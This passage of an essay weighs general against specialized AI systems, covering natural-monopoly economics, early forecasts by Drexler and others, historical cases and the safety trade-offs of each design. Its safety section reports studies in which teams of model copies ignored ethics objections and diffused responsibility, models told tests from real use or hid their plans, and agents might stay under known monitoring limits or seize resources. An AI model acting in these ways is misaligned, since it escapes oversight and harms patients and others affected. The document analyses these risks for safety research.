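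Railways are the classic example, because building a second line between two towns duplicates a huge expense. Training a frontier model is similarly expensive, while answering one more question is cheap. Narechania and Sitaraman add that a popular model collects more data from its users, which improves the model and attracts more users, until rivals can't catch up. They want governments to consider remedies such as price regulation and publicly funded competitors before that happens.

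Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that a rival doesn't have to match the best model on the day it comes out. Open-weight developers regularly release models that would have led the field six months earlier, at a fraction of the training cost. They expect this to continue, partly because a model's ability rises with training computation according to a power law, which makes the last small improvement extremely expensive. If, for illustration, a model's error rate were proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, a follower that accepted a 10% higher error rate would need only about 15% of the leader's computation (1.1⁻²⁰). Better training methods reduce the computation needed further over time.

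They also think user data has lost much of its importance. Since late 2024, developers have improved models largely by reinforcement learning in virtual environments, where a model attempts hard problems and a program checks the answers. A company with no users can pay engineers to build these environments. Harvey's Tenet fits this argument, since Harvey trained it on invented disputes. Bridgewater's private labels are a partial exception, but they belong to a customer and give no advantage to the company with the most users.

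Goldstein and Salib's reply is stronger against the data argument than against the cost argument. Two companies that train equally good models still pay twice for what one could have paid for once, so the inequality above holds. They show that a slightly older model costs little enough for many companies to enter the market. Their competition may not hold down prices for the hardest work, where customers want the best model rather than one that is six months old. Building good training environments is also a fixed cost, and it may grow.

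Fast followers could also take the revenue that pays for the next frontier model, as happened with universal chips. Goldstein and Salib accept that some market power can encourage innovation, because a company invests more if it expects to profit from the result, so they recommend that governments leave the market alone for now.

If they are right about followers, developers of specialized models, such as Bridgewater and Harvey, will keep getting strong open-weight models to start from. A monopolist could refuse to let customers tune its model, or charge more for tuning than it is worth to them.

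## Forecasts since 2019 and what history can support

Bridgewater and Harvey built their specialized models by adapting another company's general one. Drexler (2019) didn't foresee this shortcut in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the most detailed early forecast of specialized AI. He expected AI to grow into what he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a collection of services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text.

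Many AI safety researchers instead imagined a single agent that learns to improve itself and becomes far more capable than people at nearly everything. Drexler thought AI could reach the same level of ability without such an agent.

### Why Drexler saw no need for a general agent

His argument starts with AI research. If AI can gradually automate every human task, it will gradually automate AI research, which consists of human tasks. Better tools speed up the research, which produces better tools. No program in this loop has to rewrite itself. Programs were already searching for better neural network designs by 2019, although people still had to decide which kinds of design to include in the search.

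The collection can become comprehensive because developing a new service is also a service. If a customer needs something no existing service provides, development systems can interpret the request, build a new service, test it and improve it using feedback.

Drexler thought a single general agent would add little to this collection, because no task needs every ability. A translation service may need to know a lot of chemistry, but it doesn't need to drive a car or develop other AI systems. A general agent would also need all the abilities of the collection and some way of coordinating them. Putting them inside one system wouldn't simplify the problem and would make the parts harder to test. He still expected people to build general agents eventually unless they were prevented, because so many wanted to.

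Drexler also sketched a way to match requests with services. A neural network can represent a task as a long list of numbers, which works like a position on a map with hundreds of dimensions, where similar tasks are close together. If every service has a position on the same map, a program can send each request to the nearest one. Alibaba already matched customers with products this way, on a scale of billions. Each service covers part of the map, and the development services fill the gaps.

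In one sense the forecast cannot fail, because Drexler defined comprehensive services to include everything a general agent could do. Even a frontier model that did all the world's work could count as a very broad service. The forecast can be judged fairly only by his narrower claims about how developers would build such systems.

### Hanson, Ngo and Gwern

The economist Robin Hanson supported Drexler with evidence from the history of firms. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson (2019) recalls that Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few giant firms that ran everything. Most economists now think that even unregulated firms would stay much smaller than that. A firm tends to make a part itself if the part must fit closely with its main decisions, or if a supply contract would be hard to write. Otherwise it does better to buy the part. Hanson expects similar limits on how many tasks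 one AI system will take over. He had also long argued that innovation comes in many small steps, so one system is unlikely to leap far ahead of the rest.

The analogy is weaker for models than for companies. A firm with ten employees and a firm with 10,000 can use the same general model, so small firms don't imply small models. Firm size also hasn't moved in only one direction. Concentration is modestly higher now than in 1960, according to a comment under Hanson's essay.

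*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019) argues that Drexler's services would be hard to make safe individually if they were powerful, and hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent if they were weak. Ngo uses writing his own essay as an example of a task that doesn't divide well. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing.

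Ngo also points out that people use mostly the same mental abilities for all their tasks. If many AI services needed the same abilities, merging the services would be more efficient. He accepts that an advanced system might have parts, but expects parts that emerge from training to work better than parts that people design. A system that combines services for unfamiliar tasks would also need a broad understanding of the world, so Drexler's proposal would still need something like a general agent to coordinate them.

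Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, makes a different argument, about agents and tools. A tool only gives advice, such as a driving route, while an agent acts. People slow down any process in which they have to approve each action. If a person takes a share *h* of the original time and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a person's share of a task takes half the total time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. People can also make the results worse. In chess contests where each team combined people and programs, the people chose most of the moves at first, but by about 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes.

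Gwern thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools as well, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. An agent can also behave like a tool by only giving answers, so with enough training the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

Gwern's argument doesn't favour general systems over specialized ones, since a trading program can be a narrow agent and a chatbot can be a general tool. It is also only a partial objection to Drexler, whose AI services included agents with bounded tasks.

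### How the forecasts have done

Few of these forecasts included dates, so any score in 2026 is provisional. The table covers claims specific enough to check. The AI researcher Rohin Shah made one of these claims in a review that Hanson quotes.

| Forecast | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Drexler: AI speeds up AI research without an agent that rewrites itself | Right so far |
| Drexler: one system gains little from training on very different tasks | Wrong for text and code |
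| Drexler: broad systems coordinate narrower ones | Partly right |
| Shah, in Hanson: structured systems come first, then single systems beat them | Right in translation and olympiad mathematics |
| Ngo: shared abilities favour merging services | Right for text and code |
| Ngo: services replace people in most difficult jobs well before one system can do nearly everything | Doubtful |
| Gwern: agents displace tools | Right about the direction |

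Drexler's claim about research has held up best. AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, while people still direct the work and train each new model separately. But general models do much of this coding and research, whereas Drexler expected a variety of specialized tools.

His biggest mistake concerned general models. He wrote that generality was "a challenge, not a default", and found it hard to imagine how one system could generalize across all human knowledge. A month later OpenAI presented GPT-2, an early language model that could attempt several tasks without separate training for each. He did mention fine-tuning as a way to adapt a service to a similar task, but he didn't foresee that thousands of services would be adapted from the same general model.

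Suppose it costs $100 million to train a good model for one task from scratch. A general model costs $1 billion to train, plus $1 million to adapt it to each task. For ten tasks the two approaches cost about the same. For 1,000 tasks, separate models cost $100 billion and the general model costs $2 billion.

Drexler had the main idea needed for this calculation. He pointed out that if *N* self-driving cars pool their experience, the training cost per car falls to 1/*N* of the total. He applied this only to agents with similar tasks. With language models, very different tasks also share the training cost. Customers still buy specialized services, as he expected, but many of those services now run on the same few models.

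Ngo was right that merging would be efficient, because law, medicine and programming all require a model to read, reason and write. But he too was sympathetic to the idea that narrow services would come first. He thought a program might learn to imitate lawyers from court documents without learning to reason in general, but general models overtook Harvey's first legal model. His claim about human-designed parts has a mixed record. In programming contests, OpenAI's o3 did well without a hand-designed procedure, but NVIDIA's system still gained a lot from one.

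Gwern's forecast describes coding agents well, since they edit files and run programs instead of only suggesting changes. Companies have been slower to remove people from the process, judging by Pan and colleagues' 2025 survey.

### Many specialists or one big model

In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler (2025) admits that he had no idea how strong and general language models would become. He now expects large models to act as orchestrators that give detailed work to specialists.

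Part of his case rests on the compute needed for training, which is roughly proportional to a model's parameters multiplied by its training tokens. Developers usually increase both together, so compute grows with the square of the model's size. The compute needed to train one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train 10,000 models with 5 billion each, which together would have 100 times as many parameters as the large one.

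However, the same assumptions imply that the small models need 100 times as much training text in total, because there are 10,000 of them and each uses a hundredth as much as the large model. If they have to share the same text, they will spend much of their extra capacity learning the same grammar and general facts. The calculation is therefore more convincing for fields with plenty of their own data, such as weather forecasting, than for different kinds of office work.

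Drexler thinks that the main obstacles have been a shortage of experts who can train models and the difficulty of coordinating the results, and that AI is removing both. His main example is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model uses 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Some of the packages contain AI models, but Biomni is mostly evidence that a general model benefits from tools.

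The essay also describes being a generalist as a specialized role. By that definition, even a frontier model that did nearly all AI work would be one specialist among many, and no outcome could refute the forecast. To test the forecast, we would have to measure what share of AI work goes to models trained for narrow tasks.

*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts the opposite. It argues that people specialize and trade because they can't copy knowledge from one brain to another. An AI model can share its parameters like a file, so the essay expects one large model to absorb every skill. If a specialist beats the frontier models, the essay expects the next frontier model to overtake it within months.

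Harvey's experience fits this prediction, but the essay treats exceptions such as Go as minor. Protein structure, weather forecasting, plasma control and Bridgewater's filters make the list of exceptions much longer. Copying parameters is also less flexible than the essay implies. A company can copy a whole model exactly, but it can't simply move one skill into a different model, because the skill isn't stored in a separate set of parameters.

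Commenters on the essay add that a model needs information about its particular job, including the firm's documents and clients, and can process only a limited amount at once, so copies with different jobs would become specialists in practice. The author replies that the amount of job-specific knowledge is probably small, since people become competent at most jobs within six months to three years. Harvey's experiment with invented client records suggests that a model can learn a lot about one firm. But Harvey trained a separate model for this, which is closer to what the commenters expect.

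### Sorting the cases by condition

Both sides appeal to history. Hanson cites firms, and the LessWrong essay cites Sutton's bitter lesson. The cases in earlier sections are more useful when sorted by the conditions that seem to have determined their outcomes. Coordination cost mainly affects structure, and the other four conditions mainly affect scope.

| Condition | General or single system did better | Specialized or divided system did better | Exception |
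|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of general progress | Fast: Lisp machines, vector supercomputers | Slow: GPUs and TPUs after 2005 | Bitcoin chips displaced GPUs, which were still improving quickly |
| Size of the niche | Small: products that used Intel's 4004 | Large: pocket calculators, Google's TPUs, Ford's drilling machine | Compact cameras lost a market of about 100 million a year |
| Benefit from shared learning or parts | Large: word processing, translation, programming | Small: protein structure, weather, fighter aircraft | Machine tool makers shared techniques but still specialized |
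| Coordination cost | High: Prime Video's tool, early microkernels | Low: electric motors, financial research by agents | Linux stayed ahead after microkernels became fast |
| Private data | Little: Harvey's Tenet | Important: Bridgewater's filters | BloombergGPT lost despite decades of the company's own data |

Every condition in the table has an exception with a plausible explanation. Bitcoin chips were about 100 times as fast as GPUs, camera buyers already owned phones, and OpenAI had a far larger training budget than Bloomberg. But people can defend almost any rule by explaining its exceptions afterwards, so the table is a better guide to the direction of a condition's effect than to its size.

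The evidence on private data is the thinnest. All three cases are AI models from the past four years. Older technology offers almost no evidence about this condition, because a drilling machine or a processor doesn't learn from its owner's records.

Real forecasts also have to combine conditions. In legal AI, general models are improving quickly and benefit from training on other subjects, but the market is large and law firms hold a lot of private data. If each of the five conditions can be high or low, there are 32 possible combinations. The earlier sections contain only about two dozen main cases, which leaves many combinations without a precedent. History can support a statement such as "specialists gain when general progress slows", but it doesn't show how much private data would offset rapid general progress.

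### How the tally depends on layer and date

The software and machinery cases showed that the count of wins for general and specialized designs depends on the layer examined. The five cases below are not a representative sample, but they show how much that count can change.

| Case | Chip | Program | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word processing on a PC | General | Specialized | General |
| iPhone | Specialized | Specialized apps | General |
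| Data warehouse | General | Specialized | Specialized |
| ChatGPT | Specialized | General | General |
| Astra for Law | Specialized | General | Specialized |
| **Result** | Specialized, 3–2 | Specialized, 3–2 | General, 3–2 |

The chip column counts GPUs as specialized. If we count them as general instead, general chips win 4–1.

A forecast needs a date as well as a layer before anyone can score it, because the leading approach can change. In supercomputing, specialized machines were ahead in 1993, general microprocessors in 2003 and specialized processors again in 2018. In legal AI, Tenet's high ranking probably lasted only about three months.

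### Selection, dependence and the choice of comparison

People write more often about one technology displacing another than about a technology surviving competition. As an invented example, suppose that general products displace 20 out of 100 specialized ones. If historians describe half of the displacements but only a tenth of the survivals, they will write about ten displacements and eight survivals. A reader would conclude that general products win more than half the time, rather than 20% of the time. The bias could also favour specialists if people forget failed general designs such as Intel's Larrabee.

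The cases also depend on one another. General technology won at least ten times in the earlier sections, but these wins had only three main causes:

- Cheap microprocessors displaced Lisp machines, vector supercomputers and dedicated word processors.
- Smartphones displaced compact cameras, navigation units and music players.
- Large language models overtook specialists in translation, financial text, programming contests and olympiad mathematics.

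A standard formula estimates how many independent cases a group of related ones is worth. If *n* cases have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten cases with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent cases. Nobody knows the true correlation, but ten wins are much weaker evidence than they appear.

Forecasters also have to choose a *reference class*, the set of past cases they compare a new one with. For legal AI, they could choose AI tasks that use written symbols, where general models have usually caught up, or processors since 2005, where specialized designs have gained ground. Either choice is defensible and would largely determine the forecast.

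Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find a similar problem in the debate over whether AI will transform society. They argue that the disagreement is mostly about how technology changes over time, and less about AI itself. In the early 1900s, for example, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that the rate of progress would approach infinity by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but expects a new one to take over each time, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating.

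Kurzweil's distinction matters for AI architectures too. Thompson and Spanuth's model predicts more room for specialists if language models are one technology that will level off, and less if a better kind of general model replaces them in time. Past cases can't show which description is right.

A forecaster can at least choose a reference class by the conditions its cases share, before looking at how those cases turned out. For legal AI, that means cases with rapid general progress and large benefits from shared learning, whether or not they involve law or software. The forecaster can also check whether another reasonable reference class gives the same answer.

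### Where AI breaks the pattern

AI differs from the older technologies in at least three ways that affect the comparison. First, a trained model costs very little to copy. A company can run thousands of copies at once and pay only for the computing, whereas each new cardiologist needs years of training. This weakens analogies with human professions, where people specialize largely because nobody has time to learn everything. Running a large model still costs money, however, so small specialized models can be cheaper for routine work.

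One model can also take many roles. Ford had to re-equip its factories to build a new car, but a developer can turn a research agent into a reviewer by changing its instructions. Work can therefore be divided among specialized roles without specialized machines, as in Anthropic's research feature. Past successes with division of labour are good evidence for giving agents separate roles, but much weaker evidence for training separate models.

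Finally, general models can help build the specialized models that compete with them. Other general models contributed to the training of both NVIDIA's contest specialist and the translation model Qwen-MT-Lumen. *Orchestrating Intelligence* also describes NovelSeek, a multi-agent system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that develops new training methods for particular scientific tasks. This has some precedent, since Makimoto noted that better design software makes custom chips easier to produce.

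This help could offset falling prices for general models, which shrink the savings that can pay for tuning. If AI makes tuning cheaper as fast as general models get cheaper, tuning stays as worthwhile as before. But Harvey still needed two months to train Tenet, so the cost of tuning may not be falling that fast for large projects.

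## What each outcome would mean for safety

Most forecasts about AI architectures predict one of three outcomes: a single general model that does each job alone, systems that combine different specialists, or teams of copies of one frontier model. Anthropic's enzyme search used a team of copies, and Claude's research feature is close to one.

A team of copies can combine the risks of the other two designs. If the model has a blind spot, every copy has it, so adding copies doesn't help. The copies also divide the work and exchange messages, so mistakes can arise between them, as they can among specialists.

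| | One general model | Different specialists | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | One product with countless uses | Easier for each part than for the whole | One copy doesn't predict the team |
| Shared failures | The same for every user | Fewer, if the parts really differ | Large overlap |
| Unintended goals | Could arise in training | Could arise from interaction | Could arise either way |
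| Readable messages | No messages, only written reasoning | Usually readable | Usually readable, but often too many |
| Responsibility for harm | Few companies | Many companies | Few companies, but unclear inside the team |
| Power | The model's developer | Perhaps whoever runs the network | The developer and owners of many chips |

### The safety case for specialization

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that specialized systems are safer, partly because large general models are easier to attack. To keep a model from revealing personal data, developers can add a little noise to every parameter during training, but the noise does more damage in a bigger model. To remove harmful training examples planted by attackers, developers can discard unusual ones. But with many parameters, legitimate examples look unusual too, so planted ones are harder to spot. General models also learn from across the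 web, including dubious sites, and a long context gives users more room to get a model to break its rules.

They also argue that engineers can define exactly what a module should do, test it separately and give it only the access it needs. SHA-256, the function that Bitcoin miners compute, does one thing, so researchers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades. A model that only sorts documents doesn't need a webcam or an internet connection, and an attacker who takes it over can't do much without them.

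The arguments about attacks concern a model's size and training data. A huge model that offers a single service counts as specialized by El-Mhamdi and colleagues' test but still has most of the weaknesses that come with its size. The engineering argument is stronger, though a company can also restrict what a general model can access. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also concede that nobody can fully specify some useful tasks, such as translation.

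Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, point out that narrow parts can form a broadly capable whole. In their example, one agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them with code, and an orchestrator writes the financial report. None of the agents could do the whole job alone. A network of agents with enough complementary skills might do everything people routinely do, which they call "patchwork AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Such a network could emerge gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator, and nobody would necessarily have planned it or tested it as a whole.

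The paper is conceptual and contains no experiment, so it doesn't show how likely this is. It does undermine the assumption that a collection of narrow systems must have narrow abilities. But Tomašev and colleagues think such a network might be easier to govern than a single powerful model, because it is easier to set rules for what passes between agents than for what happens inside a model.

### Testing before use

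A single general model is at least the same product in testing and in use. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which results from tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. The report adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A general model also has too many uses for anyone to test them all.

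Specialists are easier to test one at a time, but a system built from them can be unsafe even if each one is safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves this by constructing two families of numbered agents. Every agent is safe on any input when it works alone, but two agents from different families are unsafe together when their numbers match. The proof doesn't show that such pairs are common. People can also deliberately split a harmful task among components that each look harmless.

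Even the order of the agents can matter. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that reordering agents that ran on a small Llama model changed approval rates by up to 59 percentage points. Ten agents can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, so a developer can't test them all.

The most detailed evidence on copies comes from two studies of Anthropic's Claude models. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams twelve tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethics. Ten were consulting jobs based on cases that US regulators had brought against companies. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on the business goals, but single agents scored 2.9 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. About a fifth of that ethics gap arose because single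 agents refused more often.

The teams' lower ethics scores came largely from how they divided and coordinated the work. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering ethics. When other agents emailed their concerns, colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to those agents.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated the cause with two programming tasks from the earlier study. In one, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents worked from 400 patient records, and the researchers tested each program on 100 other patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no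 more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average to at least $1,445.

Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The other task was to recommend 50 news articles from a collection whose most popular articles were mostly misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points worse the teams did than a single copy of the model.

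| Model | Fewer sepsis cases caught | More misinformation recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one copy, or even by testing the same team on a different task.

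Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on bystanders who don't help because other people are present. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, or fix it. Across the five models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers controlled for those three behaviours. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

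Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the best remedy, the project manager first wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and then one programmer took charge of meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent.

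Both studies use the single agent as the standard, but its answers aren't necessarily right. A program that treated every patient would score perfectly on safety but be unaffordable. The gap also varies by model and task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models, although one of them, GPT-4.1, scored low on ethics with or without a team. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed the same in the news task.

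### Failures that occur together

Using several models adds safety only if they fail on different cases. Suppose two models check the same claims and accept a false one with probabilities *p₁* and *p₂*. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. The probability that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims get past both. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured the correlation between models' errors for 15 open-weight models, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. The correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those correlations, 4.2% of false claims would get past the same-family pair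 and 3.3% past the mixed pair. Halving each model's error rate would help more than mixing families, reducing the 4.2% to 2.0% if the correlation stayed the same.

The measured benefit of mixing families was just as small. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs, compared with 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another method of reading the models' judgements, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

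Copies of one model overlap much more. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small Llama model bet on which of two answers was true. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone (70.2%). By the formula for related cases, the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a mixture of model families would be equivalent to about 2.2. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found even more overlap when small models made rough numerical estimates.

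Buying frontier models from different companies may not reduce shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge which of two answers is better. Frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with one another. Pairing a frontier model with an open-weight one lowered the correlation between their errors to 0.07.

| Study | What the models did | Same model or family | Different models |
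|---|---|---|---|
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Numerical estimates | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Begin and colleagues | Choosing the true answer | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Judging answers | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Accepting false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The studies used different tasks and measures, so each correlation is comparable only with the other one in its row. Other results vary even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, though some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 questions, while a group of other models had an average correlation of 0.90.

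Better models can make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a test with three wrong options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models agreed more often. The training that makes models pleasant to use may be part of the cause. Begin and colleagues found that the correlation between copies of one model rose from 0.56 before training on preferred answers to 0.80 afterward.

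*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such numbers depend on the baseline, since models will fail together on hard questions even if they have nothing else in common. The baseline matters when deciding whether developers have made their models too similar, but it matters less to someone using a second model as a safety check, because the check fails on the hard cases whatever the reason.

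Correlations between pairs of models also don't show how often every model fails at once. Suppose three checks each miss half of all dangers, and any two miss the same danger a quarter of the time, as independent checks would. All three might still miss the same danger a quarter of the time, or never. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model based on pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the true excess is uncertain.

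These studies mostly mix general models, so their results may not apply to mixes of specialists. A protein-structure predictor and a language model probably make very different mistakes. But Bridgewater and Harvey both built their specialists by tuning open-weight general models, and Kim and colleagues found that models with the same base architecture share more errors. If a hundred companies tune the same base model, their specialists may make many of the same mistakes.

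Shared errors can also harm people outside the system. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms with the same job opening, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same people and reject the other 75%. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants still got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of them were rejected in error.

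A failure can also spread from one part to the next, even if the parts are very different. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of a fault that passes between agents and grows into system-wide harm. One protection it describes is to run each agent on its own operating system kernel, so that a failure can't reach others on the same machine. This limits the spread of technical failures, but it can't stop an agent from accepting a false report.

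### Goals nobody intended

A model can learn the wrong goal if its training rewards an imperfect substitute for what people want, or if the model generalizes incorrectly from good examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to where the coin had been.

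A system also needs broad abilities and enough access to act if it is to pursue such a goal for long. The report concluded that AI systems lacked the abilities to escape human control, but its evidence ended in December 2025, and models have become much more capable since. According to the report, the danger also depends on how critical the systems the AI works with are, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. A general model that runs a company's servers has far more opportunity to pursue an unintended goal than one that answers questions about recipes.

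A narrow specialist seems safer on this point, which was part of the appeal of Drexler's forecast. Ngo objected that something like a general agent would have to coordinate the specialists. If a frontier model does the coordinating, it could have the same unintended goals as a model working alone, and the specialists would extend what it can do.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network could also act on a goal that none of its members has, as a corporation can. They cite research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high by watching the market, without communicating. Any harm to customers came from the programs' combined behaviour, so inspecting one program might not have revealed it. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) cites experiments in which groups of language-model agents developed shared conventions and biases. Neither paper shows that a network of AI agents has pursued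 a harmful goal for a long time.

If a model had an unintended goal, all its copies would share it. Tomašev and colleagues note that copies may coordinate better than people do because they are less likely to be at odds. Better coordination is useful when the goal is right, but it would make copies with a wrong goal harder to stop, because perhaps none of them would object.

Training agents as a team could add to the risk. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on rewards for a group's results. Its performance improves as the group grows, and the paper warns that this could give more capable systems a reason to seize resources. In tests, no agent took control from humans or joined a cyberattack, and at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report. These results are reassuring, but the tests involved plainly harmful acts. In the sepsis experiment,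 agents did their assigned jobs and left safety to others, which a test of refusals would not have detected.

### Reading what passes between the parts

When one model works alone, people can read its answers and sometimes its written reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes experiments in which models learned to hide their plans, so written reasoning isn't a complete record. A compound system leaves more evidence, because its parts must exchange messages or files. Srinivasan and colleagues could measure diffusion of responsibility only because each agent left a transcript. In the consulting study, anyone who read the emails could have seen which agents objected and who ignored them.

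The main difficulty is the volume of text. The agents in Anthropic's enzyme search used the equivalent of roughly 160 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than five working years to read that much. In practice, another model has to do most of the reading, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did for Srinivasan and colleagues. If that model has the same blind spots as the agents, it may miss the problems that matter most.

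Specialists from different companies have to communicate in a format they all understand, often ordinary text, but copies of one model don't. GPT-6 Astra did better on ARC-AGI-3 with its hidden reasoning preserved, and a team of copies might similarly do better if they shared material that outsiders can't read. But that would remove one of the main safety benefits of dividing the work.

Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping logs that nobody can alter and automatically pausing agents when their activity surges. They also want some of the triggers kept secret, since capable agents could learn to stay just below a known limit. Most of these measures still need to be developed and tested.

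### Responsibility for harm

Suppose a hospital's triage system misses a patient with sepsis. If one general model made the decision, investigators can concentrate on its developer, the hospital and any company that sold the product. If the system combined a records specialist, a diagnostic specialist and an orchestrator from three companies, each company might show that its own part worked correctly. The written specifications that El-Mhamdi and colleagues emphasize would let investigators check each part against its description, but that wouldn't help if every part met its description and the harm came from the combination.

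Tomašev and colleagues compare this with corporate law, which can hold a firm liable without first deciding which employee caused the harm. They suggest linking every agent to a legal owner and requiring agents to deposit money before accepting risky work. An agent that behaves maliciously or negligently would lose its deposit. The hard part is deciding which agents belong to the same "firm" when they have different owners and work together for only a few minutes.

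A team of copies usually has one developer and one operator, so it is easier to know whom to sue. But the operator may not have made any agent responsible for the overall result. The sepsis experiment suggests that a company should assign an agent that responsibility before deployment.

### Concentration of power

If one general model did most AI work, its developer could influence millions of decisions by changing how the model behaves. How much power that gives the developer depends partly on whether customers can switch to a close rival, which is what the dispute over natural monopoly is about. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare a do-everything AI company to a company town, where one firm was the employer, the landlord and the shopkeeper. They also cite a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud that affected US institutions and may have put Microsoft's other customers at risk.

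Copies could concentrate power further. A company that needs human employees to do something harmful has to persuade many people, any of whom might refuse or tell a journalist. With copies, it mainly needs one compliant model and enough chips to run them. The refusals in the *Avalon-M1* tests suggest that training can preserve some resistance, but the company that trains the model also decides what it refuses.

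Many specialized systems could spread power among many developers, unless one company owns them all. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a group of agents, or whoever controls it, could accumulate so much computing power that the rest of the market couldn't compete. They recommend limiting this accumulation, but a powerful company or the agents themselves might take over the system that enforces the limits.

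Makers of specialist systems depend less on a few large developers if they build on open-weight models, but this also gives more people the opportunity to misuse AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily.

### Laws with compute and revenue thresholds

The EU, California and New York identify the most capable models partly by the amount of computing used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶, including the developer's later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply only to developers that have such models and annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses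 the same revenue figure.

These thresholds apply to models and their developers, so the training compute of a compound system's parts isn't added together. If a company combines 20 specialist models, each trained with 10²⁴ operations, the total is twice the EU threshold, but each model reaches only a tenth of it. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its abilities and number of users, but this power too applies to individual models.

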